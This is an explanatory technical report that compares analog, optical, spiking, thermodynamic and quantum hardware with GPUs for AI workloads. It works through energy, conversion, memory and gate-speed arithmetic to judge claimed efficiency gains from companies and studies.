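Most of the arithmetic in AI is multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix, a large table of numbers. In a language model, the list holds the current state of the calculation and the matrix holds weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that this work grows with the square of the model's width (the length of the list), while most other steps grow only in proportion to it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288, so its matrix multiplications take thousands of times as many operations as its other steps. A device that could only multiply by a matrix could therefore do nearly all the arithmetic, and both electric currents and light can perform this multiplication without logic gates. Transistors still have to supply the numbers, read the results and do the remaining steps.

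### Multiplying with electric currents

An analog memory array is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The chip applies a voltage to each row, and the current through each resistor equals the voltage times the resistor's conductance, which represents a weight. The currents in each column add up in a single wire. With 0.1 and 0.2 volts on two rows and conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens in a column, the column carries 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 microamperes. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers usually represent each weight as the difference between two resistors' conductances.

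The resistors keep their values when the power is off. In phase-change memory, for example, pulses of heat switch a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a glassy state that conducts poorly, and mixtures of the two store values in between. The chip does not have to fetch the weights from a separate memory, which would take 20 picojoules for a 4-bit weight at 5 picojoules per bit. A GPU spreads this energy over many requests by using each weight it fetches for all of them. With 100 requests at a time, fetching takes 0.2 picojoules per multiplication, so an analog array saves the most energy when a machine handles few requests at a time.

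Analog weights are less exact than digital ones because resistors differ from one another and their values drift over time. According to *Beyond Silicon*, engineers often train a digital simulation of the device and copy the weights onto the hardware, but they usually have to calibrate the simulation to each chip. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, add that most commercial versions of these memories still store only one bit per cell.

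### Conversion overhead and the size of the array

A digital-to-analog converter must turn each input number into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter must turn each output current back into a number. The energy, time and chip area that this takes are the conversion overhead. An array with n rows and n columns needs n conversions at the input and n at the output, but it does n² multiplications. The energy per multiplication is therefore

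E = E_cell + (E_in + E_out)/n,

where E_cell is the energy used in one resistor and E_in and E_out are the energies of one input and one output conversion. Suppose that the two conversions together take 5 picojoules, a figure chosen for illustration. The overhead per multiplication is then 0.31 picojoules for an array of 16 by 16, 0.02 for 256 by 256 and 0.005 for 1,000 by 1,000. At its peak, a B300 uses about 0.56 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition, so only the larger arrays offer a big saving.

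Noise limits how large an analog array can usefully be. If every input and weight lies between −1 and 1, the sum of n products can be anywhere between −n and n. But positive and negative products mostly cancel, so a typical sum is only about √n. An 8-bit converter divides the full range into 256 steps. With n at 256, each step is 2 units wide and a typical sum of 16 spans eight steps. With n at 1,024, each step is 8 units wide and a typical sum of 32 spans only four. Making the array four times as wide therefore loses one bit of precision, though designers can recover some of it by cutting off the rare large sums.

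A more precise converter would restore the lost bit but use more energy. Where thermal noise sets the limit, halving the noise takes about four times the energy, so the larger array saves no energy even though each conversion serves four times as many multiplications. For less precise converters, an extra bit may only double the energy, and then the larger array still halves the overhead. Long wires are a further problem because their resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the far end of a row.

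The formula also assumes the weights stay in place. Loading new ones means writing n² cells, as many writes as the multiplications that follow. If a model is too big for the array, the chip must use each set of weights for many inputs before replacing it.

### When only part of the cost falls

The arithmetic for energy savings applies to any part of the cost. If a new device makes a fraction f of a job's cost k times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

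1/((1 − f) + f/k).

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law and usually apply it to programs that can run only partly in parallel. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that is 80 percent parallel. Four processors speed it up 2.5 times, and no number of processors can speed it up more than five times.

If a device makes 60 percent of the cost a thousand times cheaper, the new cost is 0.4 + 0.6/1,000 = 0.4006 of the old one, a 2.5-fold improvement. Making the same part only ten times cheaper would give a 2.2-fold improvement. Increasing f therefore helps much more than increasing k. *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), a post by the optical chip company Lightmatter, applies the same reasoning to carbon nanotube transistors. Since wires use about half of a chip's energy, even perfect transistors would only double its efficiency.

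When the saving is only in electricity, the formula applies twice, first to the electricity bill and then to the total cost. If 60 percent of an H100's electricity use were reduced a thousandfold, its electricity bill would fall by about 60 percent. With electricity at 4 percent of the total cost, the total would fall by only about 2.4 percent.

### Analog chips compared with GPUs

IBM's HERMES, a research chip published in 2023, contains 64 arrays of phase-change memory. Katti and colleagues report that it performs 2.5e12 operations per joule in its high-precision mode and 9.8e12 in its low-precision mode. They give 5.65e12 for the H100 GPU, but that figure counts operations the chip skips because they involve a zero. Without them, the H100 performs 2.8e12 8-bit operations per joule. HERMES is slightly less efficient than the H100 in high-precision mode and 3.4 times as efficient in low-precision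 mode. The HERMES figures include its converters. The H100 figure includes the power drawn by its main memory, which HERMES doesn't need for its weights.

HERMES compares poorly with an H100 on hardware cost. An H100 performs 5.5 times as many operations per square millimeter as HERMES does in its faster mode, though HERMES is made with a much older 14-nanometer process. The HERMES chip holds about 4 million weights, in arrays of 256 rows and 256 columns. A language model with 70 billion weights would need roughly 17,000 of these chips, while one H100 can store that model at 8 bits per weight. Katti and colleagues consider the variability of the memory cells and the small number of weights per chip to be bigger obstacles than the energy used by the converters.

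Attention, the step in which a language model compares the current word with earlier ones, needs memory that can be rewritten quickly and often, because the model stores new values for every word it processes. Phase-change cells wear out and take too long to rewrite. In 2025, Leroux, Manea and colleagues designed an attention circuit made of gain cells, which store each value as a small electric charge and are quick to rewrite. They estimated that it would run attention up to 100 times faster than a GPU, using up to 10,000 times less energy. The circuit passes results between its two multiplications as electrical pulses, which avoids a digital conversion. It also computes with the earlier words' values where they are stored, so it does not have to fetch them.

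The estimate comes from simulation and covers only attention. The other layers, which hold most of a model's weights, would still run elsewhere. If attention used 30 percent of a model's energy (again an illustration), making it 10,000 times more efficient would reduce the model's total energy use by a factor of 1.4.

### Multiplying with light

An optical multiplier represents one number by the brightness of a beam and the other by the fraction of the beam that an element transmits. A modulator, a device that electrically controls how much light gets through, sets the brightness. If the brightness is 0.6 and the element transmits half the light, the output is their product, 0.3. A detector that collects light from many such elements adds up their products.

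Many designs use interference to set the fraction of light that passes through. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines the halves. The share of light that leaves through one exit is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the delay expressed as an angle. All the light leaves through that exit when there is no delay, and half of it does when the delay is a quarter of a wave (90 degrees). Networks of interferometers can multiply by any matrix. Some quantum computers also use light, but they compute with the quantum states of single photons rather than with brightness.

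Light crosses a chip without charging wires, and beams of different colors can pass through the same element at once. But higher precision requires more photons. When a detector receives N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, therefore takes roughly 256² = 65,536 photons. At 0.17 attojoules per infrared photon, that is 11 femtojoules for each output. Four bits take only 0.04 femtojoules, and 12 bits take almost 3 picojoules. Lightmatter says the energy needed for optical computing grows exponentially with precision, and sees an opportunity in AI's shift toward numbers with fewer bits.

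Lightmatter's own processor, published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most complete demonstration so far. It ran ResNet, which recognizes images, and BERT, which processes text, with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic and without retraining either model. It uses a 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one exponent. The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 8e11 operations per joule. A B300, released the same year, performs 1.8e12 16-bit operations per joule, more than twice as many.

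Lightmatter's power figure is for the whole package of six chips, so it should include the converters, but it is unclear from the post whether it includes reading from external memory. The package contains a million optical components and 50 billion transistors. An H100, with 80 billion transistors, performs about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second. The optical processor therefore needs nearly ten times as many transistors to work at the same rate, in addition to its optical parts. Lightmatter presents the processor as a look ahead and says its current business is connecting chips with light. These optical links move data between ordinary processors, where transistors still do the arithmetic.

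The startup Neurophos plans a much denser optical processor. Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that conventional optical modulators are about 2 millimeters long and that the company's are about 10,000 times smaller. A 1,000 by 1,000 array of them would fit on 25 square millimeters and run at 56 gigahertz. The first product, the Tulkas T100, would perform 470 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits while drawing 1 to 2 kilowatts, which works out to 2.4e14 to 4.7e14 operations per joule.

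*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the power draw of Nvidia's Rubin at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. At 35 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, not counting skipped zeros, Rubin performs 1.5e13 to 1.9e13 operations per joule. The energy efficiency Neurophos projects is therefore 12 to 31 times as high. The projected speed matters more for cost. If a T100 cost as much as a Rubin and were used as heavily, the hardware cost of each operation would fall by a factor of 13.

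The published specifications do not fully account for that speed. A million multiplications and a million additions, performed 56 billion times a second, come to 112 petaFLOP/s, about a quarter of the T100's figure. Jacobs reports that only one such array fits on the company's first die and that the T100 uses a dual-reticle design, with twice the silicon area a chipmaker can print at once. The doubled area could explain only half of the fourfold difference, leaving a factor of two unexplained.

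Most of the T100's energy would go to its converters. At 470 petaFLOP/s, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs per array, the chip would make about 4.7e14 conversions a second. Even if the chip used all its power for them, each conversion could use no more than 2 to 4 picojoules. Each converter would also have to make 56 billion conversions a second.

Memory limits what the chip can do. A million 4-bit weights occupy half a megabyte. If the T100's memory were as fast as a B300's, loading them would take about 62 nanoseconds, or 3,500 cycles of the optical array. To stay busy, the array would have to use each set of weights on at least 3,500 inputs. That is possible when a language model processes a long prompt, because it can process all the words together. Neurophos expects this to be the chip's first use. It is much harder when the model generates its answer one word at a time. The company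 has raised $110 million, is building a proof-of-concept chip, and does not expect to ship the T100 before 2028. Even then, it expects to make thousands of chips rather than tens of thousands.

### Spiking chips

In a spiking, or neuromorphic, chip, each artificial neuron is usually a digital circuit that keeps a running total. Each incoming pulse adds the weight of its connection to the total, which slowly decays between pulses. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends its own pulse and resets. With a threshold of 1, pulses weighted 0.4 and 0.7 make the neuron fire if they arrive close together, but neither is enough alone.

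Since a pulse is either present or absent, the chip can add weights without multiplying them. It adds weights only for neurons that fire, so it does a twentieth of the additions if one neuron in 20 fires during a step, but skips none if they all fire.

Intel's Loihi 2, released in 2021, is one of the most advanced of these chips. Katti and colleagues put its efficiency at 1.5e13 operations per joule, five times that of an H100 at 8 bits. It has no analog converters and keeps its weights in on-chip memory. About 58 Loihi 2 chips would match the peak speed of an H100 on a fifth of the power, but they would need twice as much silicon. Where electricity is 4 percent of the total cost, the energy saving would lower that total by about 3 percent, not counting the cost of the extra silicon.

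Katti and colleagues also list BrainScaleS-2, a research chip with analog neurons. It performs about 9e9 operations per joule, 1/300 as many as the H100, so analog circuits do not guarantee efficiency. Katti and colleagues think the best near-term uses of spiking chips are in robots and sensors, where power is scarce and the input changes only occasionally. In data centers, the obstacles are that spiking networks are hard to train and their software is immature.

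The GPU figures in this table leave out skipped zeros and include the power of the GPU's main memory.

| Processor | Precision | Operations per joule | GPU | Converters counted | Main memory counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES, Katti and colleagues | High- and low-precision modes | 2.5e12 and 9.8e12 | H100, 8-bit: 2.8e12 | Yes | None used for weights |
| Loihi 2, Katti and colleagues | Weights up to 8 bits | 1.5e13 | H100, 8-bit: 2.8e12 | None needed | None used for weights |
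| Optical processor, Lightmatter | 16-bit, shared exponents | 8e11 | B300, 16-bit: 1.8e12 | Yes | Not stated |
| T100 (projected), Jacobs | 4-bit | 2.4e14 to 4.7e14 | Rubin, 4-bit: 1.5e13 to 1.9e13 | Yes | Not itemized |

### Drawing random values from noise

Some AI programs need random values. An image generator, for example, randomly selects one picture from an enormous number of plausible ones. A digital computer does this by calculating probabilities and generating random numbers. Thermodynamic computers use electrical noise instead, and engineers program them by choosing which results the noise will produce most often.

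Normal Computing, a company in New York, has built a prototype with eight cells on a circuit board. Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* explains that programmable circuits link the cells and that noise makes their voltages fluctuate. In a single cell whose energy is ½ax² at voltage x, the average of x² is kT/a, so measuring the strength of the fluctuations gives 1/a. In a network of linked cells, the same measurement gives the inverse of a matrix.

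Accuracy improves only with the square root of the number of samples, so each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many samples. An ordinary processor can invert an eight-by-eight matrix in roughly 500 multiplications, so the prototype demonstrates the principle but not an energy saving. Digital equipment outside the cells sets the links and records the voltages, and a fair comparison would have to include the energy it uses. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, reported in March that Normal Computing had a working chip, the CN101.

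Other samplers use cells called p-bits, short for probabilistic bits, which can take only two values, +1 and −1. Each p-bit adds up its neighbors' values, multiplied by programmable weights, and a higher sum makes +1 more likely. The probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the scaled sum, so it is 50 percent when s is 0 and 88 percent when s is 2. If all the p-bits keep updating, the grid continues to fluctuate, but the probability of finding it in a state with energy E becomes proportional to e^(−E). The weights determine the energy of each state, and training adjusts them until states that look like the training data have low energy.

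The grid can get stuck. Pictures of dogs and pictures of airplanes are both plausible, but almost nothing between them is, so a high energy barrier separates the two groups. If crossing the barrier requires 10 more units of energy, the chance of crossing is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. The better the model fits complicated data, the higher the barriers become and the longer sampling takes.

### The 10,000-fold estimate

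*An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that gets around this problem by dividing the work into steps. The design, from MIT and the startup Extropic, starts from random dots and passes them through up to eight grids of p-bits, each of which removes some of the noise. Each grid makes only a small change, so its energy barriers stay low. The design uses only ordinary transistors, whose electrical noise supplies the randomness. *npj Unconventional Computing* published the study in July 2026.

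The estimated energy of one image is the number of grids, times the updates per grid, times the cells per grid, times the energy of one cell update:

8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules ≈ 20 nanojoules.

Jelinčič and colleagues compared this with neural networks on a GPU that produced images of similar quality, and found that the GPU would use about 10,000 times as much energy. The images are small pictures of clothing in pure black and white. They built and measured only the circuit that makes the random bits, modeled the energy of the sampler's other circuits, and simulated the whole machine on GPUs. Their energy model includes sending data between the cells and the edge of the chip, but not moving it to another chip, and they treated the energy used by the memory that holds the weights as negligible.

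The factor is also larger because the GPU baseline is an A100, a chip from 2020, doing 32-bit arithmetic at 4.9e10 operations per joule. With 16-bit numbers, which are enough for most neural networks, the A100 is 16 times as efficient as this baseline and a B300 is 37 times as efficient. If the image model ran equally well at 16 bits, the advantage would fall to about 600-fold over the A100 and 270-fold over the B300. However, the baseline also assumes that the GPU always works at its peak, which makes the factor smaller than it would be with a real GPU.

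The hardware saving would be much smaller than the energy saving. About a million cells would fit on a chip 6 millimeters on a side, enough for 25 copies of the eight-grid chain. A cell needs about 100 nanoseconds to produce a fresh random value, so each grid's 250 updates take 50 microseconds. With all the grids running at once, the chip would make about 500,000 images a second, or 14,000 per square millimeter. Based on the study's energy ratio, an A100 would make about 2,400 per square millimeter. The A100's 16-bit arithmetic would more than cancel the sampler's sixfold advantage.

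The advantage also shrinks on a harder task. For small color photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues had to add a neural network that translates between pictures and p-bits. It was about a tenth the size of a network that did the entire job, and they estimated a total energy saving of roughly tenfold. The partial-acceleration formula gives the same figure, since with f at 0.9 the total cannot improve more than tenfold even if the sampler uses no energy. They describe this hybrid as a first attempt and expect training both parts together to improve it. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* calls scaling to larger AI workloads unresolved.

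### From simulations to machines

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) applies the same approach to language models. The company estimates that its planned Z1 chip, paired with a programmable digital chip for the operations that don't suit Z1, would use less than 1 percent of the energy that an H100 uses. For that estimate to hold, the digital chip alone must use less than 1 percent of the energy that the H100 needs for the whole job.

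The models are unusually sparse. In the version designed for Z1, each output depends on only four inputs, compared with thousands in an ordinary language model. GPUs are built for dense matrices and gain little from this sparsity, so a buyer would want a comparison with a dense model that writes equally well. Extropic (2026) lists Z1 as at tape-out, the stage when a finished design goes to the manufacturer, and plans early access in 2027. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) judged in July that a commercial chip based on the Extropic and MIT design was probably years away. In August, *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) showed how to build longer programs from chains of sampling operations, but all its demonstrations ran in software.

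Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has proposed letting the physical system do all the denoising. In *Generative thermodynamic computing*, Whitelam (2025) simulated a network of fluctuating circuits and trained the links between them so that the network's natural motion turns noise into pictures. *Physical Review Letters* published the study in January 2026. TechRadar's *Could 'thermodynamic computing' unlock the true possibilities of AI?* reports that the system produced handwritten digits, and that proponents claim such machines could use one ten-billionth of the energy of standard computers. Whitelam said that nobody yet knows how to design a thermodynamic computer that matches an image generator such as DALL-E.

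A ten-billion-fold energy saving is not plausible for a complete machine. Suppose a digital network needs a million operations to draw a digit of 28 by 28 pixels. A B300 would use about 0.3 microjoules for this at 8 bits. If a converter used 1 picojoule to read each of the 784 pixels, reading the picture would take about 0.8 nanojoules. The saving could then be at most about 350-fold, even if the physical process used no energy.

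*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a working machine. In a test, it searched for low-energy states of a large three-dimensional grid, a standard optimization problem. With a million p-bits, it reached the target 17 to 25 times faster than a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy, based on the GPU's recorded power draw. A smaller machine with about 50,000 p-bits, running well above its normal clock speed, used less than 2 percent of the GPU's energy. Both the machine and the GPU code were general-purpose. The comparison excludes a faster GPU method because it works for only one version of the problem.

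| Sampler | Task | Energy saving over a GPU | Basis | Converters and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million p-bits, *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* | Optimization on a grid | 3.6 to 5.1× | Working machine, recorded GPU power | Not itemized |
| Hybrid, Jelinčič and colleagues | Small color photographs | About 10× | Simulated | Translating network counted |
| Z1 with a digital chip, Extropic | Sparse language model | Over 100× | Estimated | Digital chip counted |
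| Sampler alone, Jelinčič and colleagues | Black-and-white clothing pictures | About 10,000× | Modeled, random-bit circuit measured | On-chip transfers only |
| Fluctuating circuits, TechRadar | Image generation | 10 billion× claimed | Simulated | No hardware to count |

The million-p-bit machine solves these problems about 17 to 25 times faster than the GPU but uses only 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy, so it must draw nearly five times as much power. At 17 times the GPU's speed, it would lower the hardware cost per problem only if it cost less than 17 times as much as the GPU.

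## Quantum computers

Designers of optical, analog and superconducting processors try to make each operation cheaper. A quantum computer's operations are much slower and more expensive, but it can solve certain problems with far fewer of them. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop, current quantum technology will probably never perform elementary operations faster than ordinary chips, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them.

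### Qubits and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit has an amplitude for each value, and measuring it gives 0 or 1 with probabilities equal to the squared sizes of the amplitudes. The measurement destroys the original state. A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every possible string of n bits, and a single quantum gate can change them all.

300 qubits have about 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, but measuring them yields only 300 bits. The number of amplitudes is the basis of a popular claim, which appears in Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025), that 300 qubits can store more information than there are particles in the known universe. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for some problems.

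The best-known general method is Grover's algorithm, which searches a list of N candidates for the one that passes a test. Each candidate's amplitude starts at 1/√N. Each step applies the test to all candidates together and raises the correct candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N, so a measurement is almost certain to find it after roughly 0.8√N steps. With a million candidates, that takes about 785 steps, while an ordinary computer needs 500,000 tests on average. This is a quadratic speedup, because an ordinary computer needs roughly the square of the number of steps Grover's algorithm takes.

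### Error correction and gate speed

Today's qubits typically make one error every 100 to 1,000 gates, but useful algorithms need millions of gates or more. Engineers therefore spread the state of one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check them for errors without measuring that state. The code distance is the minimum number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit unnoticed. If the physical qubits' error rates are low enough, each increase in distance divides the logical error rate by a constant factor.

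This protection makes computation slow. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a Toffoli gate, the reversible version of AND, takes about 170 microseconds on superconducting qubits. This assumes a code distance of 30, which requires 5.5 × 30 rounds of error checking at 1 microsecond each. An ordinary chip performs a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond. The quantum gate also occupies many thousands of qubits, because the machine has to prepare a special state for it from noisier copies. Computers built from trapped ions, which are charged atoms held by electric fields, would need about 17 milliseconds per gate.

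*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) makes more generous assumptions. It considers a machine that may exist in the coming decades, with 10,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 10 microseconds.

### The crossover for a quadratic speedup

Suppose that testing one candidate takes k operations, that a GPU performs R operations per second, and that a logical gate takes t seconds. The GPU needs Nk/R seconds to search N candidates, and the quantum computer needs √N × k × t. The two times are equal when

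√N = R × t, and both searches then take k × R × t² seconds.

If R is 10¹⁵ and t is 10 microseconds, the two computers are equally fast when √N is 10¹⁰, so the quantum computer is faster only if there are more than 10²⁰ candidates. If each test takes 1,000 operations, the quantum computer needs 10¹⁰ × 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to search 10²⁰ candidates. The result is proportional to the square of the gate time, as the table shows.

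| Logical gate time | Candidates at the crossover | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanoseconds | 10¹⁴ | 100 seconds |
| 1 microsecond | 10¹⁸ | 12 days |
| 10 microseconds (Hoefler and colleagues) | 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| 170 microseconds (superconducting, Babbush and colleagues) | 3 × 10²² | 900 years |
| 17 milliseconds (trapped ions, Babbush and colleagues) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 million years |

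Most of the assumptions behind these figures favor the quantum computer. The calculation counts one logical gate as one GPU operation, but a 16-bit multiplication takes about 200 logical gates. The machine that Hoefler and colleagues imagine has room for 21 multipliers and completes one multiplication every 95 microseconds on average. At that rate, the three-year search would take about 290 years.

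The calculation also assumes only one GPU. Dividing a search among 100 GPUs makes it 100 times faster, but dividing it among 100 quantum computers makes it only 10 times faster, because each machine has a hundredth of the candidates but still needs a tenth of the steps.

### Which speedups survive

Babbush and colleagues applied the same reasoning to simulated annealing, a method that looks for good solutions to a problem by making random changes. One step takes 440 milliseconds on their quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on one core of an ordinary processor. For each size of speedup, the table gives the shortest run in which the quantum computer would finish first. With a cubic or quartic speedup, the ordinary computer needs the third or fourth power of the number of quantum steps. Only a quadratic speedup is known for this method, so the other rows are hypothetical.

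| Speedup | Against one core | Against a machine 1,000 times faster | Against one a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 5 hours |

If Toffoli gates took a tenth of the time, the 880 years would become 8.8 years, and even if they took a hundredth, the run would still last a month.

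Hoefler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculating how many operations each test could contain if the quantum computer is to beat one special-purpose chip within 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. A quadratic speedup allows only 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication per test. A cubic speedup allows 45,800 multiplications, and a quartic one allows 2.8 million.

Later work mostly agrees. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a study of a financial calculation, gives a less pessimistic estimate because its circuits are more efficient, but finds that the quantum computer has an advantage only on very large problems. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites two further analyses with the same result and concludes that ordinary hardware still mines bitcoin faster and more cheaply. The course text *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*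 (2025) expects no practical gain from Grover's algorithm any time soon, though it warns against underestimating future hardware.

*Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) presents the most substantial challenge. A quantum walk explores many possible states in superposition, whereas an ordinary program would move among them at random. Under the same optimistic assumptions about hardware, the best earlier method would overtake ordinary computers only after about 1,000 years, and the new method would do so in less than a day. The improvement comes from a better algorithm rather than faster gates, so a poor estimate for one algorithm doesn't rule out a practical one for the same problem later.

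Exponential speedups are much less sensitive to slow gates. The standard example is Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers and could break common encryption. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) finds that the algorithm's usefulness depends mainly on when someone builds a machine with enough qubits. Google researchers have mentioned the mid-2030s as a possible date for breaking a widely used form of encryption.

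### Loading data

Even an exponential speedup can disappear if the computer has to read a lot of data first. Hoefler and colleagues assume that each of the 10,000 logical qubits can take in one bit per gate. That is a billion bits per second in total, a ten-thousandth of the rate of an A100. At that rate, a language model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each would take over nine minutes to load. A B300 reads the same weights from its memory in 9 milliseconds. A model uses all its weights for every word it generates, and 10,000 qubits cannot store them between words, so the quantum computer would have to load them again each time.

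Many proposed algorithms therefore rely on quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would look up many stored items in superposition. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) explains that correcting QRAM's errors would take work proportional to the size of the whole memory, which would cancel the advantage of a fast lookup. Some algorithms tolerate enough errors to work without correction, but nobody has built a practical QRAM for them.

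### Neural networks

Gundlach and colleagues surveyed quantum algorithms for several steps in running and training neural networks. None has a proven speedup that would make it worth using for the large, dense networks behind today's language models. Multiplying two matrices of width N takes about N³ operations by the usual method and about N² on a quantum computer with QRAM. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the quantum computer would need at most about 12,000 times fewer operations. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer would multiply 16-bit numbers nearly 20 billion times more slowly than an A100, so it would still take over a million times as long to multiply the matrices.

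The gain for attention is even smaller at most text lengths, since it grows only with the square root of the length. Grover's algorithm could also search for the best settings for training a network, but it would gain an advantage only with about 10²⁴ or more candidate settings. The largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to train a neural network in a time that hardly grows with its size. Their method turns the training steps into one huge system of linear equations, which a quantum computer can solve exponentially faster if certain conditions hold, including that the network is very sparse and its training is stable. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko et al., 2026) estimates what this would take in practice for a network that keeps only 100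 nonzero weights.

For solving the equations alone, the quantum computer overtakes an ordinary one at about 1,000 parameters. But each measurement destroys the solution, so reading out the weights requires solving the equations repeatedly, which raises the crossover to about a million parameters. Both comparisons assume that the ordinary computer also solves the equations, though nobody trains networks that way. When the comparison is with normal training, the crossover is near 10²¹ parameters, and the run would take more than 10²⁰ seconds, or three trillion years.

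Wolf and colleagues assume a logical gate of 10 nanoseconds, a thousand times faster than that of Hoefler and colleagues, and an ordinary computer that performs only 10⁹ operations per second. Against a GPU at 10¹⁵, the crossover would move up by roughly another factor of a million. These assumptions favour the quantum computer, but Wolf and colleagues also put it at a disadvantage by using a slower equation solver than Liu and colleagues. They use it because it is the only one with a published estimate of the resources it needs on error-corrected hardware. Even with a better solver, the quantum method could be at most about 100 times faster than normal training, because it still needs an ordinary computer to calculate one gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) for every 100 training steps, while normal training calculates one for every step.

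Researchers could also train quantum circuits in place of ordinary neural networks. Gundlach and colleagues report that these circuits are hard to train, because the signal used to adjust them often becomes vanishingly small, and that they showed little or no advantage in recent benchmarks. Those tests used small or simulated machines, so larger machines could give different results.

The strongest recent result is a proof that a small quantum computer can classify data, or reduce it to its main patterns, in cases where an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*). The quantum computer makes a small rotation for each piece of data and then discards that piece, so it needs no QRAM. In simulations with film reviews and measurements of gene activity, the quantum computer needed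 fewer than 60 logical qubits, while an ordinary computer needed ten thousand to a million times as much memory.

A million times 60 is only 60 million stored numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each, and a B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory. The advantage would become valuable only for datasets too large to store, though in theory it grows quickly with size. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes about as long and may be faster in practice. The method also trains simple classifiers, not deep networks.

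### Machines in late 2026

In October, Quantinuum (2026) reported the lowest logical error rate so far. Its Helios computer holds 98 trapped ions, and a logical qubit made from 37 of them had about five errors per million rounds of checking. Google's 105-qubit superconducting chip, Willow, had about 772 per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

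These figures describe stored qubits, and computing with them causes more errors. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about one error per 14,000 uses of a simple gate between two logical qubits. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts the first practical uses at a million to a billion operations and broad usefulness at a billion to a trillion.

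Other builders have used more logical qubits. In July, IBM (2026) announced a computation with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, which take more resources. It ran in about 15 minutes, and IBM says that leading classical methods would take infeasibly long. The task has no direct use, because it was a variant of a benchmark that involves producing random patterns. Better classical programs sometimes overturn such claims. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes an earlier quantum calculation of a magnetic material that seemed to beat ordinary computers until classical programs reproduced it.

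Neutral-atom machines are advancing too. A Harvard-led group demonstrated the main elements of error correction on 448 atoms in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026) reports that Infleqtion linked 30 logical qubits made from 80 physical ones. That is fewer than three physical qubits per logical qubit, so the protection against errors is necessarily weak.

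Quantinuum plans to make Apollo, a fully error-corrected computer, available by 2029. The company projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with one error per trillion operations. This is consistent with its measurements, in which errors fell twelvefold each time the code grew by one step. At that rate, reducing errors from five in a million to one in a trillion would take six or seven more steps, and each logical qubit would then consist of about 270 to 330 physical ones. The projection depends on errors continuing to fall at the same rate in a machine 300 times larger.

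In 2025, IBM announced plans for a machine named Starling to run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits by 2029. The three-year search described earlier needs 10¹³ gates, 100,000 times as many.

### The cost of a logical operation

Builders rarely publish the prices of whole systems, so cloud rents are the best available guide. Gundlach and colleagues found that IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor rented for $1.60 per second, or $5,760 an hour, 800 times the rent of a B300. They assume a clock speed of about 2 megahertz and a hundredfold slowdown for error correction, which leaves roughly 10,000 logical steps per second. Since several qubits can work in parallel, they estimate that a dollar would buy about 10⁵ logical gates. A dollar spent on GPUs buys about 10¹⁸ operations, 10¹³ times as many.

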